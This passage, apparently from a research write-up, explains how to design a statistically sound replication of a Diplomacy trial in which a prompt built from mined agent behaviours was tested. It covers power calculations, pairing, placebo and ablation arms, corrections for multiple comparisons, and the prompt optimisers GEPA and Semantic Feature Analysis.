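A repeat of the trial should include enough games to detect a gain smaller than 5.45. Researchers are more likely to publish a small experiment when chance has inflated its result, so the first estimate of an effect tends to be too high. Prompts can also work best in the conditions their developers used. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, gains were two thirds smaller on a later year of data than on the year the agents had tuned on. If the Diplomacy gain shrank as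 much, detecting it would take 167 games per arm.

The number of games needed also depends on the spread of results. If the baseline's true standard deviation is 4.8, as in the benchmark, the requirement rises from 19 to 24 games for the full gain and from 74 to 93 for half of it. But if the prompt works by producing a few early wins, a smaller gain would probably mean fewer of them and so less spread, in which case 74 could be too many. A pilot of about ten games per arm would help estimate the spread, but its estimate of the gain would be too noisy to plan around.

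Researchers can also save games by playing more of them with the new prompt, whose results vary more. The most efficient split is in proportion to the standard deviations, here about 3.6 to 1. Playing 22 games with the new prompt and seven with the standard one would give the same power as 19 with each, for a total of 29 games instead of 38. Equal numbers are safer, though, because this split relies on the standard prompt's results being as steady as they looked.

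Two arms of 74 games would cost between about $110 and $1,850, depending on the model, which is modest next to the $30,000 spent on training. This estimate assumes the same rates as Duffy and colleagues, who paid between $15 and $250 to benchmark a model over twenty games.

Tests of coding agents need similar numbers of runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* estimates that, on its task, detecting an upgrade to the underlying model takes about 21 runs of each version, and telling different agents apart takes roughly 39 to 113. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), differences between configurations explained 46.1% of the variance in scores among genuine attempts, and differences between repeated runs of the same configuration explained the other 53.9%. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), one configuration led by 0.300 on one task in a single run, but the lead disappeared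 when the author ran each configuration three more times.

Sample sizes from other studies are comparable only if a "run" means the same thing. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, calculate that detecting a two-point improvement typically takes nine runs per agent. Each of their runs covers all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, so nine runs amount to 4,500 attempts. Averaging over so many tasks reduced the typical standard deviation between runs to 1.5 percentage points. A Diplomacy run is a single game, so its result is not averaged over many tasks in this way.

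### Pairing games by seed and opponents

Another way to reduce the noise is to play the two arms in matched pairs. Both games in a pair use the same opponents and the same random seed (the number that starts a program's random choices), and only France's prompt differs. Some line-ups are easier to beat than others, but this affects both games in a pair, so subtracting one score from the other cancels it out.

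Here are four invented pairs, each against a different set of opponents:

| Opponents | Standard prompt | With patterns | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34 | 37 | 3 |
| B | 37 | 41 | 4 |
| C | 39 | 42 | 3 |
| D | 42 | 48 | 6 |

The average gain is 4 points. Treating the arms as unrelated gives a standard error of 2.83 and a $t$ of 1.41, which is unconvincing. But the four paired differences vary much less than the scores do. The standard error of their mean is 0.71, so $t$ rises to 5.66 and the p-value falls from about 0.2 to about 0.01.

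The benefit depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the two scores in a pair. Miller gives the standard error as

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{SE_1^2 + SE_0^2 - 2\rho\,SE_1\,SE_0}$$

When both arms have the same spread, a correlation of 0.5 halves the variance of the difference. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of a third, but the formula gives a half.) With the unequal spreads in the Diplomacy trial, the same correlation would reduce the variance by only about 26%, lowering the requirement from 19 games per arm to 14 pairs. A correlation of 0.2 would lower it to 17 pairs.

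Games that share a seed may be almost uncorrelated. Diplomacy has no dice. Softmax, which runs a separate Diplomacy environment for language models, notes that the outcome depends entirely on what the players promise and order. When France always starts from the same position, the seed can affect only the models' random choices. Once France sends a different message, the other players read different text, and the same random numbers no longer lead to the same replies.

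Bjarnason and colleagues ran coding agents ten times on each task and compared the transcripts token by token. Repeated runs typically diverged within the first 1% of the transcript, even at temperature 0, the setting at which a model should always choose its most likely next token. In one case, two runs had the same first 93 tokens. One then searched a single file and the other a whole directory, and only the second solved the problem.

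Setting the temperature to 0 therefore doesn't remove the noise, and it can change what the experiment measures. One of their agents solved 31.4% of tasks at its normal temperature and 20.4% at 0. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce variance.

Yan and colleagues' published $t$ matches the formula for unpaired arms. If all the games used the same opponents, pairing them would probably have helped little. Pairing is more useful when the opponents vary, so a repeat could use several line-ups, some with stronger models and some with weaker ones, and play the same number of games with each prompt against every line-up.

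More line-ups also reduce uncertainty about how much the gain varies with the opposition. Hundreds of games against one set of opponents would measure the gain precisely, but only against those opponents. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) makes a similar distinction between variation across tasks, some of which are harder than others, and an agent's inconsistency on the same task.

Games against the same line-up are not fully independent, and treating them as independent can make the error bars too narrow. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which allows for correlation within each group. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. For a repeat of the Diplomacy trial, the simplest approach is to average the gain for each line-up and analyse those averages.

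Duffy and colleagues hold conditions constant with "Critical State Analysis", which saves a position from the middle of a game and replays a single phase from it 30 to 120 times. This uses about one eightieth of the tokens that the same number of full games would need. For example, they set up a position in which all six other powers considered Turkey an enemy, and recorded how often a power softened its attitude after Turkey tried to persuade it. A similar test could show whether ultimatums make a neighbour back down. It would miss any later harm, such as the neighbour taking revenge three game years later, so full games would still be needed to confirm the result.

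### Error bars with few games

Miller recommends reporting a standard error with every score and calculating a 95% interval as the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. Miller had large tests in mind and suggests that new ones include at least 1,000 questions.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that many tests are much smaller. They simulated pass/fail tests with 3 to 100 questions and checked how often the intervals contained the true success rate. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. The rate was lower for smaller tests, and paired comparisons had the same problem.

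Those figures apply to pass/fail results, not game scores, but the choice of method also matters in the Diplomacy trial. With ten games per arm, the 1.96 rule gives an interval for the gain of 0.3 to 10.6, which excludes zero. Welch's method allows for the uncertainty in the standard deviations, and its interval of −0.4 to 11.3 includes zero. With twenty games per arm, both intervals exclude zero.

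Welch's method still assumes that the averages roughly follow a bell curve, and a few early wins could make that a poor approximation. A permutation test avoids this assumption. It pools all the scores, splits them at random into two groups many times, and counts how often the groups differ by at least as much as the real arms did. The test requires the individual scores, so readers cannot run it on the published averages.

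Wins are pass/fail results, so Bowyer and colleagues' advice applies to them directly. They recommend a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every win rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After $w$ wins and $l$ losses, the plausible win rates follow a Beta distribution:

$$\theta \sim \text{Beta}(1 + w,\; 1 + l)$$

In Duffy and colleagues' test, for example, Devstral-Small won three of ten games with the original prompt and nine of ten with their hand-written aggressive prompt. These results give Beta(4, 8) and Beta(10, 2) distributions for the two win rates, and a 99.6% probability that the aggressive prompt's win rate is higher. Fisher's exact test, which is more conservative, gives a p-value of 0.02.

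Ten games per arm were enough in that case because the win rate tripled. If the ten patterns had raised wins from one in ten to three in ten, the same calculation would give only about an 84% probability that they helped.

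## Comparison arms that show where a gain comes from

A trial with two arms can show only that the added text as a whole raises the score, however many games the trial includes. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested their ten patterns together. Other parts of the text, such as the opening orders for France, may also have helped. Further arms can separate these explanations by changing one part of the added text and keeping the rest.

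### The arms

In this table, the "full prompt" is the standard prompt plus all ten rules and thirty excerpts. Every arm except the last uses the untrained agent.

| Arm | Rival explanation | Score if the rival explanation is right | Score if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo text of equal length | Any long addition helps | Close to the full prompt | Close to the standard prompt |
| Same headings and rules, excerpts from early training | Any diplomatic messages will do as examples | Close to the full prompt | Below the full prompt |
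| Rules without excerpts | The excerpts do all the work | Close to the standard prompt | Above the standard prompt |
| Excerpts without rules | The rules do all the work | Close to the standard prompt | Above the standard prompt |
| Rules and excerpts from randomly chosen features | The model that writes the rules gives good advice from any material | Close to the full prompt | Below the full prompt |
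| Patterns that fell during training | Any behaviour from the transcripts helps | Close to the full prompt | At or below the standard prompt |
| Rules from a summary of the same transcripts | Internal features are unnecessary | Close to the full prompt or above it | Below the full prompt |
| One reflection call by a strong model | The trained agent is unnecessary | Close to the full prompt or above it | Below the full prompt |
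| Trained agent with the standard prompt | The prompt captures everything useful that training taught | Close to the full prompt | Above the full prompt |

Every arm should put the added text in the same position and open it with the same statement that these behaviours are associated with success. That statement would be untrue of the placebo, but removing it there would change two things at once.

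Excerpts from the first few training steps are a demanding control because the agent had barely changed by then, so its messages resemble what the untrained agent would write anyway. If these early excerpts work as well as late ones, the gain does not come from anything the agent learned in training. Researchers should choose both sets in the same way and from the same phases of the game, so that late excerpts don't do better just because they describe stronger positions.

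The two arms that separate rules from excerpts matter because the agent can copy an excerpt without learning the pattern it illustrates. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends a similar control for agents with memory. One arm reuses the raw record of earlier work, with no written lessons, to check whether the benefit comes from copying useful text out of that record. In the Diplomacy prompt, an excerpt under "calculated risk-taking" lists three exact orders for France's first turn. If the excerpts alone perform as well as the full prompt, the next version to try is one without those orders.

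The random-feature arm tests whether the mining contributes to the gain. Researchers draw features at random, have the same language model describe and group them, apply the same filter for interestingness, and write ten rules with three excerpts each. Whoever makes the final choice of patterns should not know which set is random. This arm is necessary because language models already contain a good deal of knowledge about Diplomacy and can turn almost any list of features into sensible advice.

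Research on automatic prompt optimisers suggests that this danger is real. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a model revise a prompt after seeing questions, its answers and the correct answers. In some runs they replaced the correct answers with wrong ones. The prompts derived from wrong answers did not do significantly worse in any of 12 comparisons on science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic. Six of these comparisons used only five prompts on each side and would probably have missed even a large difference, but the other six used thirty on each side. The researchers think the optimiser mostly adds general guidance, such as advice to reason step by step, and seldom learns from particular questions.

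Selection can still matter. *MemSkill* (2026) describes an agent that learns which of its stored skills to use. Replacing this learned choice with a random one lowered the agent's score on a test of long conversations from 53.8 to 48.4 with a LLaMA model and from 54.1 to 42.8 with a Qwen model.

The arm with falling patterns is harder to build for Diplomacy. The only falling pattern among the twelve published SAE hypotheses is tool errors, and telling an agent to make more errors would obviously hurt it. A fair version needs strategic habits that declined, written up as confidently as the rising ones. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) shows one way to match the two. It used GPT-5.5 to write pairs of skills with the same intended scope, one useful and one harmful, and then gave them to a coding model on 30 tasks. The model succeeded on 40% of tasks with the useful skills, 20% with the harmful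 ones and 23% with none. The last two results differ by one task, so the harmful skills may have had no effect.

In the reflection arm, a strong model reads some of the untrained agent's own games, good and bad, and rewrites the prompt once. This requires no trained agent, so if the rewritten prompt did as well as the full prompt, there would be little reason to train an agent just to mine the transcripts.

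The trained agent gives a rough ceiling, which allows the gain to be expressed as a share of what training achieved:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\bar S_{\text{full}} - \bar S_{\text{standard}}}{\bar S_{\text{trained}} - \bar S_{\text{standard}}}$$

If the trained agent averaged 50, for example, the published scores would give 5.45 / 11.8, or 46%. The trained agent's score is only a rough ceiling because the agent trained on ten-phase games with a reward that counted messages. In longer games scored by survival and supply centres, a well-prompted agent could outscore it.

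### What the placebo should contain

Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, tested plans for customer-service agents in a simulated shop against a placebo. One arm received a plan written for the task. Another received words from the shop's policy in random order, with the same word count and wrapper as the plan. The plans raised success by 7.2 percentage points over the placebo, and the placebo raised it by 1.9 points over no added text (interval −3.5 to 7.1).

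The result suggests that the plans help because of their content rather than their length, but it is fragile. The 90% interval for the main gain is 1.2 to 13.4 points, and the more usual 95% interval would extend roughly to zero. Two of the four models are also influential enough that leaving out either one makes the 90% interval include zero. Because shuffled words are unreadable, the comparison can't show whether coherent but useless text would have done as well as the plans.

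*Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (Huang, 2026) compared guides written by a language model with a coherent placebo. The model wrote one guide for each of four kinds of data-science work. The placebo was a guide to office supplies with the same layout and, to within 1%, the same number of tokens. Across 56 tasks and nine model configurations, models passed 68.3% of tasks with no guide, 66.9% with the placebo and 67.5% with the real guide. The real guide therefore scored 0.6 points higher than the placebo, with an interval from −2.2 to 3.4. This result shows that professional-looking advice can have no measurable benefit, though mined rules could do better because the model wrote these guides without studying any transcripts.

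A placebo can make results worse. On Huang's data-cleaning tasks, the pass rate was 57.1% with no guide and 52.4% with the office-supply guide. In *VibeMemBench* (2026), three coding models read a short passage about a woman who cooks dumplings, the weather and a sleeping cat. Their solve rates were 0.7 to 3.4 points lower than with no passage, though all three intervals include zero. In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026), models answered a question after reading solutions to unrelated problems. Of their 192 wrong answers, 104 matched an answer from one of those solutions.

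Researchers should compare the full prompt with both the placebo and the standard prompt. If the standard prompt averages 38 points, the placebo 36 and the full prompt 40, the content adds four points over the placebo, but the user gains only two over the standard prompt.

The opposite danger is that the placebo improves play. Duffy and colleagues found that models gave more valid orders when the prompt repeated the list of possible moves, and also when it left out the history of earlier orders. A placebo for Diplomacy should therefore not restate the rules or describe the map. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) describes a search for irrelevant text that would change a model's answers. On some mathematics tasks, such text steered the model towards even or prime numbers better than a direct instruction did. Researchers who chose a placebo after seeing its results could therefore pick one that made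 the model do well or badly. It is safer to write several placebos before the first game, each with ten headings and thirty quotations on a subject such as the history of mapmaking, and to use all of them.

### Checking that the agent followed the prompt

A rule can work as intended only if the agent acts on it, so researchers should also measure the behaviour it asks for in every arm. Psychologists call this a manipulation check. For ultimatums, a language model that isn't told which arm each message came from could read a random sample of France's messages and mark those that offer a choice and state a consequence. Researchers should compare the share of messages marked, because an agent that survives longer writes more.

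| Behaviour | Score | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| More frequent | Higher | The rule may have worked as intended |
| More frequent | No higher | The agent followed the rule, but it didn't help |
| No more frequent | Higher | Something else in the text helped |
| No more frequent | No higher | The agent ignored the rule, so the behaviour remains untested |

*FinPersona-Bench* (2026) gave simulated investors a persona, then at every step repeated the persona's instructions, repeated legal boilerplate of the same length, or added nothing. A separate classifier read the investors' explanations and gave the intended persona an average probability of 66.5% with no reminder, 62.7% with the boilerplate and 87.3% with the persona's instructions. The reminder's content, rather than its length, changed how the investors explained their decisions.

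SAE features can serve the same purpose. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) compared how features responded to a reminder about false correlations and to a neutral reminder of similar length. The neutral reminder produced smaller or inconsistent changes. In Diplomacy, researchers could run the Gemma reader on the new games and compare its ultimatum feature across arms. They would still need to count ultimatums by meaning, because the feature may react only to certain wordings.

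A prompt can change a model's behaviour without improving its performance. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) tested 36 prompts for classifying online comments. Of these, 14 clearly raised the model's accuracy on its weaker class and 17 clearly lowered it. None significantly improved a measure that weighs both classes equally, because gains on one class came with losses on the other.

The check should also confirm that the agent received the text. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, 25 of the 265 matched pairs had at least one conversation that ended before the program had inserted the plan or the placebo. The researchers kept these pairs in the main analysis (known as intention-to-treat) because dropping cases for what happened after the start can make the arms unequal. Without these pairs, the gain was 7.5 points instead of 7.2.

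It is tempting to go further and ask whether games with more ultimatums had higher scores. This is much weaker evidence than assigning the rule at random, because the agent decides when to issue an ultimatum and its decision depends on how the game is going. Suppose twenty games with the full prompt look like this:

| France's position in 1903 | Games | Ultimatums per game | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
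| Strong | 10 | 6 | 46 |
| Weak | 10 | 2 | 36 |

Games with more ultimatums scored ten points higher, but the same table would result if ultimatums had no effect and France issued more of them when it was strong. The bias can also make a useful tactic look harmful, if France threatens everyone when it is desperate. Adjusting for the number of centres in 1903 would help, but other differences would remain, such as how much the neighbours trust France.

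If researchers instead include the ultimatum rule in a random half of the games, strong and weak positions should be about equally common in both halves at the moment the rule takes effect. Any difference in average score between the halves is then due to the rule or to chance. If the rule adds four ultimatums per game and two points to the score, each extra ultimatum adds about half a point, provided the rule affects the score only through ultimatums. Researchers can't make this calculation from the published trial because all ten rules changed at once.

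### Removing rules one at a time

Testing every rule separately sounds like the obvious solution, but it needs an enormous number of games. If the ten rules contribute equally to the 5.45-point gain, each is worth 0.545 points. A prompt with nine rules will probably produce scores about as variable as one with ten, so both arms have a standard deviation of around 8.06. For 80% power,

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2 \times 8.06^2}{0.545^2} \approx 3{,}430$$

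games per arm. Ten arms with one rule missing, plus the full prompt, come to about 37,700 games. At the rates Duffy and colleagues paid, that would cost between $28,000 and $470,000, whereas the original training cost about $30,000. Correcting for ten comparisons with the Bonferroni method, which divides the 0.05 threshold by ten, raises the requirement to about 5,800 games per arm.

The source of a gain is much easier to find if one rule accounts for all of it, since 35 games per arm would then be enough before any correction. Melcer and colleagues found a prompt of this kind. It had eight sections of advice on logic puzzles, and they tested the prompt with each section removed in turn, then tested each section alone. The section that stood out told the model that the puzzles always have definite answers. This is false, but it raised accuracy because the model had been answering "unknown"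 far too often. The section came from another model's mistaken feedback. Even a rule that clearly works may therefore work for a reason its author didn't intend.

Removing one rule at a time can also mislead when rules overlap. The rules on coalition building and formal pacts both encourage France to make agreements. If either is enough on its own, removing just one won't change the score, so both will look useless even though removing them together would lower it.

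A factorial design would need about 6,900 games in total to detect an effect of 0.545 points for each of the ten rules, compared with 37,700 for removing one rule at a time from the complete set. It includes each rule in half of the prompts, in combinations chosen so that the rules vary independently, so every game provides evidence about all ten rules. A standard set of 32 of the 1,024 possible prompts is enough to separate the effect of each rule from the joint effect of any two, although it can't distinguish some of those joint effects from one another.

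Even 6,900 games is a lot, so it makes sense to test the rules in groups first. One group could contain the five rules about cooperation and analysis (coalitions, exchanges, pacts, spheres of sovereignty and other players' incentives). The other could contain the five about force and cunning (military strength, ultimatums, self-reflection, hostility to Germany and risk-taking). The four prompts to compare would then contain neither group, only the first, only the second, or both. If all ten rules are equally useful, each group is worth about 2.7 points, and 69 games per prompt, or 276 in all, would be enough to detect an effect of that size. Researchers could then split only the group that helps.

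Comparing the four prompts would also show whether the groups interact, for example whether threats undermine offers of alliance. Detecting an interaction takes four times as many games as detecting a main effect of the same size, so a pilot could detect only a large interaction. Researchers should replace a missing group with placebo text to keep prompt length constant.

Huang's study crossed two components in the same way. All the guides had a core procedure, and the versions differed in whether they included worked examples and reference notes:

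| | No reference notes | Reference notes |
|---|---|---|
| No worked examples | 67.5% | 67.3% |
| Worked examples | 68.5% | 67.5% |

The notes lowered the pass rate by 0.2 points without examples and by 1.0 points with them, so the interaction was −0.8 points. None of these differences is statistically significant. Huang made the versions by deleting sections instead of having a model rewrite the guide, so they differed only in which sections they contained. The table of arms already includes the same two-by-two design for Diplomacy, made up of the standard prompt, the arm with only rules, the arm with only excerpts, and the full prompt.

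A component can hurt by conflicting with the task's instructions, as in one of Huang's failed cases. The task was to fill in missing ages with the median, but the reference notes recommended copying the previous value. The model followed the notes and failed. A general rule such as "refuse disadvantageous DMZ proposals" could similarly override France's judgement about a particular offer.

### Which edits help and which harm

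The logs of prompt optimisers are an easier source of evidence about individual edits, because they contain thousands of revisions with scores before and after. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (Gong and Wen, 2026) analysed 2,095 revisions from one optimisation framework, covering five models and eleven sets of questions. It used GPT-4o to rate each prompt on twelve features, such as clarity and the amount of irrelevant material, and searched separately for inserted phrases such as "make sure to" or "step by step".

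For each feature, let $T_i$ be 1 if revision $i$ increased it and 0 otherwise, and let $Y_i$ be the change in accuracy. Gong and Wen compared the weighted averages

$$\bar Y_1 - \bar Y_0, \qquad \text{where} \quad \bar Y_t = \frac{\sum_{i:\,T_i=t} w_i\,Y_i}{\sum_{i:\,T_i=t} w_i}$$

The weights $w_i$ give more influence to revisions that were unlikely given the earlier prompt, which makes the two groups similar in length, number of examples and other recorded properties. Four associations survived correction for multiple comparisons:

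| Edit | Type of task | Associated change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| More redundant or irrelevant material | Sequential reasoning | −6.0 points |
| More advice to monitor one's own reasoning | Sequential reasoning | +6.2 points |
| Instructions such as "make sure to" or "do not" | Mathematics | −10.3 points |
| Requests to be brief or simple | Logic | −8.3 points |

These results are useful mainly as ideas for experiments. Optimisers tend to add instructions after a prompt has failed, and they usually change several things at once, so an edit can be associated with poor results that it didn't cause. The models already averaged 97% on the mathematics questions, which left little room for any edit to help. Most of the apparent harm in mathematics came from one set of questions, where the unadjusted drop was 27.7 points, compared with 1.9 on the other set.

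The finding about irrelevant material also conflicts with a second analysis in the same paper. Gong and Wen use word count as a proxy for irrelevant material, yet longer prompts were associated with a gain of 9.7 points on sequential reasoning. They present the two measures as agreeing, although the associations have opposite signs.

If the general picture is right, the same edit can help on one task and hurt on another. Diplomacy resembles none of these tasks, so we can't directly infer from them which edits would help there. But it is risky to assume that a rule such as "reflect explicitly on strategic manipulation" can't hurt.

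The effect of a prompt's wording can also be too small to detect against the ordinary variation between runs. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) compared several prompt styles on a graph problem, scoring each program by the largest graph it could handle. Every style had at least one run that got no higher than 87 and at least one that reached 183 or more. The differences between styles were consistent with chance (p = 0.97), so a single run of each would have produced a meaningless ranking.

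### Deriving the prompt more than once

The Diplomacy trial tested one prompt, but its conclusion is about the method that produced it. Running the method again would give a different prompt, because the excerpts are drawn at random and language models describe and group the features. Playing more games with the first prompt can't show how much the results depend on which prompt the method happened to produce.

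*Semantic Feature Analysis* (David, Mulian and colleagues, 2026) suggests how much scores can vary between rewrites of the same prompt. A language model read successful and failed attempts at a task and rewrote the agent's prompt in one step, three times for each set of questions. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, the three rewritten prompts scored 48.7%, 25.7% and 21.0%, compared with 41.0% for the original. Testing only one rewrite could therefore have made the method look either helpful or harmful. The three rewrites drew on different amounts of data, which may explain part of the range. On two other sets of questions, the ranges were 8.3 and 2.6 points.

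By contrast, scores varied by only about two points when the researchers repeatedly tested a fixed set of their own rules. They derived those rules by a different method, which extracts features from transcripts, and they note that they never repeated the derivation. *Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization* (2026) has the same gap, because it ran each optimiser once per dataset to save money and then tested the resulting prompt many times. Narrow error bars from such a test apply only to that prompt, so the reliability of the method remains unknown.

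With $D$ derived prompts and $g$ games for each, the standard error of the method's average score is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_d^2}{D} + \frac{\sigma_g^2}{D\,g}}$$

where $\sigma_d$ is the standard deviation between prompts and $\sigma_g$ the standard deviation between games with the same prompt. Suppose $\sigma_d$ is 3 points and $\sigma_g$ is 8.06. One prompt with 75 games gives a standard error of 3.1, while five prompts with 15 games each give 1.6 for the same number of games. Extra games with a single prompt can never bring the error below 3.

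Melcer and colleagues derived thirty prompts for each of their simpler methods but only five for methods that tested several candidates at each step. Their experiments cost about $42,500, which helps explain why such repetition is rare. For Diplomacy, repeating the mining costs little once the transcripts exist. Five derivations would be reasonable, each with a new sample of trajectories, new descriptions and new excerpts. The random-feature arm also needs several draws, because a single set that happened to work well could make the mined patterns look worthless. These repeats don't measure variation between training runs, which would require training the agent again.

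### Held-out games and a fixed analysis

Anyone who tries several prompts and keeps the best will overestimate its benefit. In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, the best of 36 prompts for classifying comments improved accuracy on the worst-served group by 0.019, but the best of 36 equally good prompts would appear to gain 0.027 by chance. On a different task, the best prompt's gain was 2.7 times the chance level, so correcting for chance doesn't rule out real improvements.

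The same calculation for Diplomacy, with twenty games per prompt and a standard deviation of 8.06, gives each average a standard error of 1.8 points. The best of ten equally good prompts would typically score about 2.8 points above their true average by chance, which is half of the published gain. Yan and colleagues do not describe choosing among prompts by their game results, but researchers who revise the rules after watching some games would face this problem. They should choose the wording on one set of games and report the score from another, with new seeds and line-ups.

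Results should be reported for each line-up as well as overall. *p1* (2026) finds that differences between system prompts shrink when a test pools many varied tasks. In Diplomacy, a prompt that helps against trusting opponents and hurts against suspicious ones could similarly appear to have no effect on average.

Before the test games begin, the researchers should write down the main comparison, the outcome, the number of games, the statistical test and how they will treat games that crash. They should fix the number of games because someone who checks the result every few games and stops at the first significant one will often find an effect that isn't there. They need a rule for crashes because a longer prompt may cause more of them. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* registered its placebo in this way, including the rule for choosing the unrelated solutions.

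Adding arms also adds chances for a false alarm. If nine independent comparisons each have a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 37%. Holm's method limits this chance by testing the p-values from smallest to largest against thresholds that start strict and gradually loosen. For three comparisons, the thresholds are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05. With p-values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.04, only the first counts as significant, because the second misses its threshold and the procedure stops there. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the gain for one Qwen model had a p-value of 0.017 before Holm's correction for five models and 0.086 after it.

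Testing in a fixed order avoids most of this loss. The researchers first compare the full prompt with the standard one. If the difference is significant at 0.05, they compare the full prompt with the placebo, then the random-feature prompt, then the summary-based prompt, stopping at the first comparison that is not significant. They have to set the order in advance, but each test can use the full 0.05 threshold.

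This approach can also reduce the number of games needed. If the added text makes scores as variable in the other arms as it did in the published trial, each arm needs about 138 games to detect a 2.7-point difference between two arms. All eleven arms would then need about 1,500 games, costing roughly $1,100 to $19,000. If the full prompt does no better than the placebo, the researchers can skip most of those games.

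## Whether internal features add anything to reading the transcripts

An SAE is worth using if it leads to a better prompt than a language model could write from the same transcripts at the same cost. The fair test is to have a language model write two prompts from the same games and show it the SAE's results for only one of them. No published study seems to have done this for an agent's prompt, and Lamsiyah and colleagues describe none in the main text of their survey of 138 SAE studies. Yan and colleagues compared meta-features with hypotheses from plain summaries, but they measured how well each helped judges recognise late transcripts, not how well an agent played.

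Gemma's features come from the text alone, so they can only make a pattern easier or cheaper to find. Their value depends on how much a language model finds without them.

### GEPA

GEPA, the prompt optimiser built by Agrawal and colleagues, improves a prompt by trial and error. It divides the available tasks into a learning set and a comparison set, then repeats four steps:

1. Choose one of the prompts found so far and run the agent with it on a few learning tasks.
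2. Show a language model the prompt, the trajectories, the scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error messages, and ask for a revised prompt.
3. Run the revised prompt on the same tasks and discard it if the average score does not rise.
4. Otherwise, score it on all the comparison tasks and add it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the comparison tasks. But it doesn't always revise the best prompt along the way, because that tends to trap the search in one strategy. It keeps every prompt that leads on at least one comparison task (the "Pareto frontier") and picks among them in proportion to how many tasks each leads. Here are invented Diplomacy scores for three prompts:

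| Prompt | Trusting opponents | Suspicious opponents | Aggressive opponents | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44 | 36 | 37 | 39.0 |
| B | 38 | 41 | 35 | 38.0 |
| C | 40 | 36 | 34 | 36.7 |

GEPA would revise A two thirds of the time, B one third, and C never. A search that always revised the best prompt would revise only A, so it would never build on B's success against suspicious opponents. On four tasks with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, GEPA's rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the best prompt and 5.1 for keeping the top four.

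GEPA needs many attempts. With this model, it used between 1,839 and 7,051 per task. At the rates Duffy and colleagues paid, even 1,839 Diplomacy games would cost roughly $1,400 to $23,000.

Noisy scores are also a problem. Suppose GEPA compared five games with the old prompt and five with the new one, and scores for individual games had a standard deviation of 8. A revision with no effect would pass step 3 half the time, and one that lowered France's true average by 2.7 points would pass about 30% of the time. Luck would also determine which prompt scored highest against each set of opponents, unless GEPA played several games against each.

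GEPA can make a poor starting prompt worse. In *Reflection in the Dark*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave it a defective prompt for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and accuracy fell from 23.81% to 13.50%. Their own method, VISTA, reached 87.57% from the same prompt. VISTA proposes several labelled explanations for the failures and tests them in parallel before changing the prompt. A prompt search could test hypotheses mined with an SAE at the same stage.

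GEPA is also limited because it shows its language model only a small, arbitrary batch of trajectories at each step. *Contrastive Reflection for Iterative Prompt Optimization* (2026) instead looks for a group of similar tasks with many failures and shows the language model those failures beside successes on similar tasks. The aim is to find what separates good behaviour from bad on the same kind of task, as in comparing better and worse Diplomacy games within a group.

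### Semantic Feature Analysis

David and colleagues avoid the search altogether. Their method, Semantic Feature Analysis, works from transcripts the agent has already produced and never tests a candidate prompt. Its "features" are properties that a language model identifies in the text, so it needs no SAE. The steps are:

1. Group the agent's outputs by the system prompt that produced them, since an agent may use separate prompts for searching, summarising and answering.
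2. Label each run as a success or a failure, usually from the benchmark's score.
3. Have a language model restate each output as a clean sentence.
4. Show a language model 20 successful and 20 failed outputs, and ask which kinds of property distinguish them, such as the action taken, its object or a stated condition.
5. Sort the values of each property into clusters, and record which ones appear in each run as a row of ones and zeros.
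6. Train a decision tree to predict success from these rows.
7. Give a language model the current prompt, the features and the tree's rules, and add the corrections it writes to the prompt.

The tree chooses each split by how much it reduces Gini impurity, a measure of how mixed a group is. If a share $p$ of the runs in a group succeed, the impurity is

$$G = 1 - p^2 - (1-p)^2$$

Gini impurity is 0.5 for an even mixture of outcomes and 0 if all the runs have the same outcome. Suppose 50 of 100 Diplomacy games went well. France made specific offers in 40 games, of which 32 went well, and made none in the other 60, of which 18 went well. The impurities of the two groups are 0.32 and 0.42, for a weighted average of 0.38, so the split reduces impurity by 0.12. The decision tree can then split each group again. The new splits might show, for example, that threats are associated with success only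 in games where France also made offers, which a separate score for each feature would miss.

In a small demonstration, an agent was instructed to "Reject users that are unauthorized and untrusted" and had to decide whether to allow a user who was authorised but untrusted. The designers wanted it to refuse, but the wording is ambiguous, and the agent was right only half the time. After the method added two corrections, a gpt-oss-120b agent was right 87% of the time. One correction was to refuse if either condition held. The other was to allow only users who were not both unauthorised and untrusted, which repeats the original ambiguity.

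The main experiment used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the agent and compared eight arms on four benchmarks at three budgets. These are the scores, in percent, at the highest budget:

| Arm | How it changes the prompt | IFBench (following instructions) | HotpotQA (combining facts) | HoVer (finding documents) | GAIA (web research) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | No change | 44.1 | 41.0 | 49.3 | 70.0 |
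| Semantic Feature Analysis | Adds corrections from existing transcripts | 59.2 | 73.3 | 52.3 | 77.1 |
| GEPA | Revises and tests prompts | 48.8 | 71.0 | 51.7 | 73.8 |
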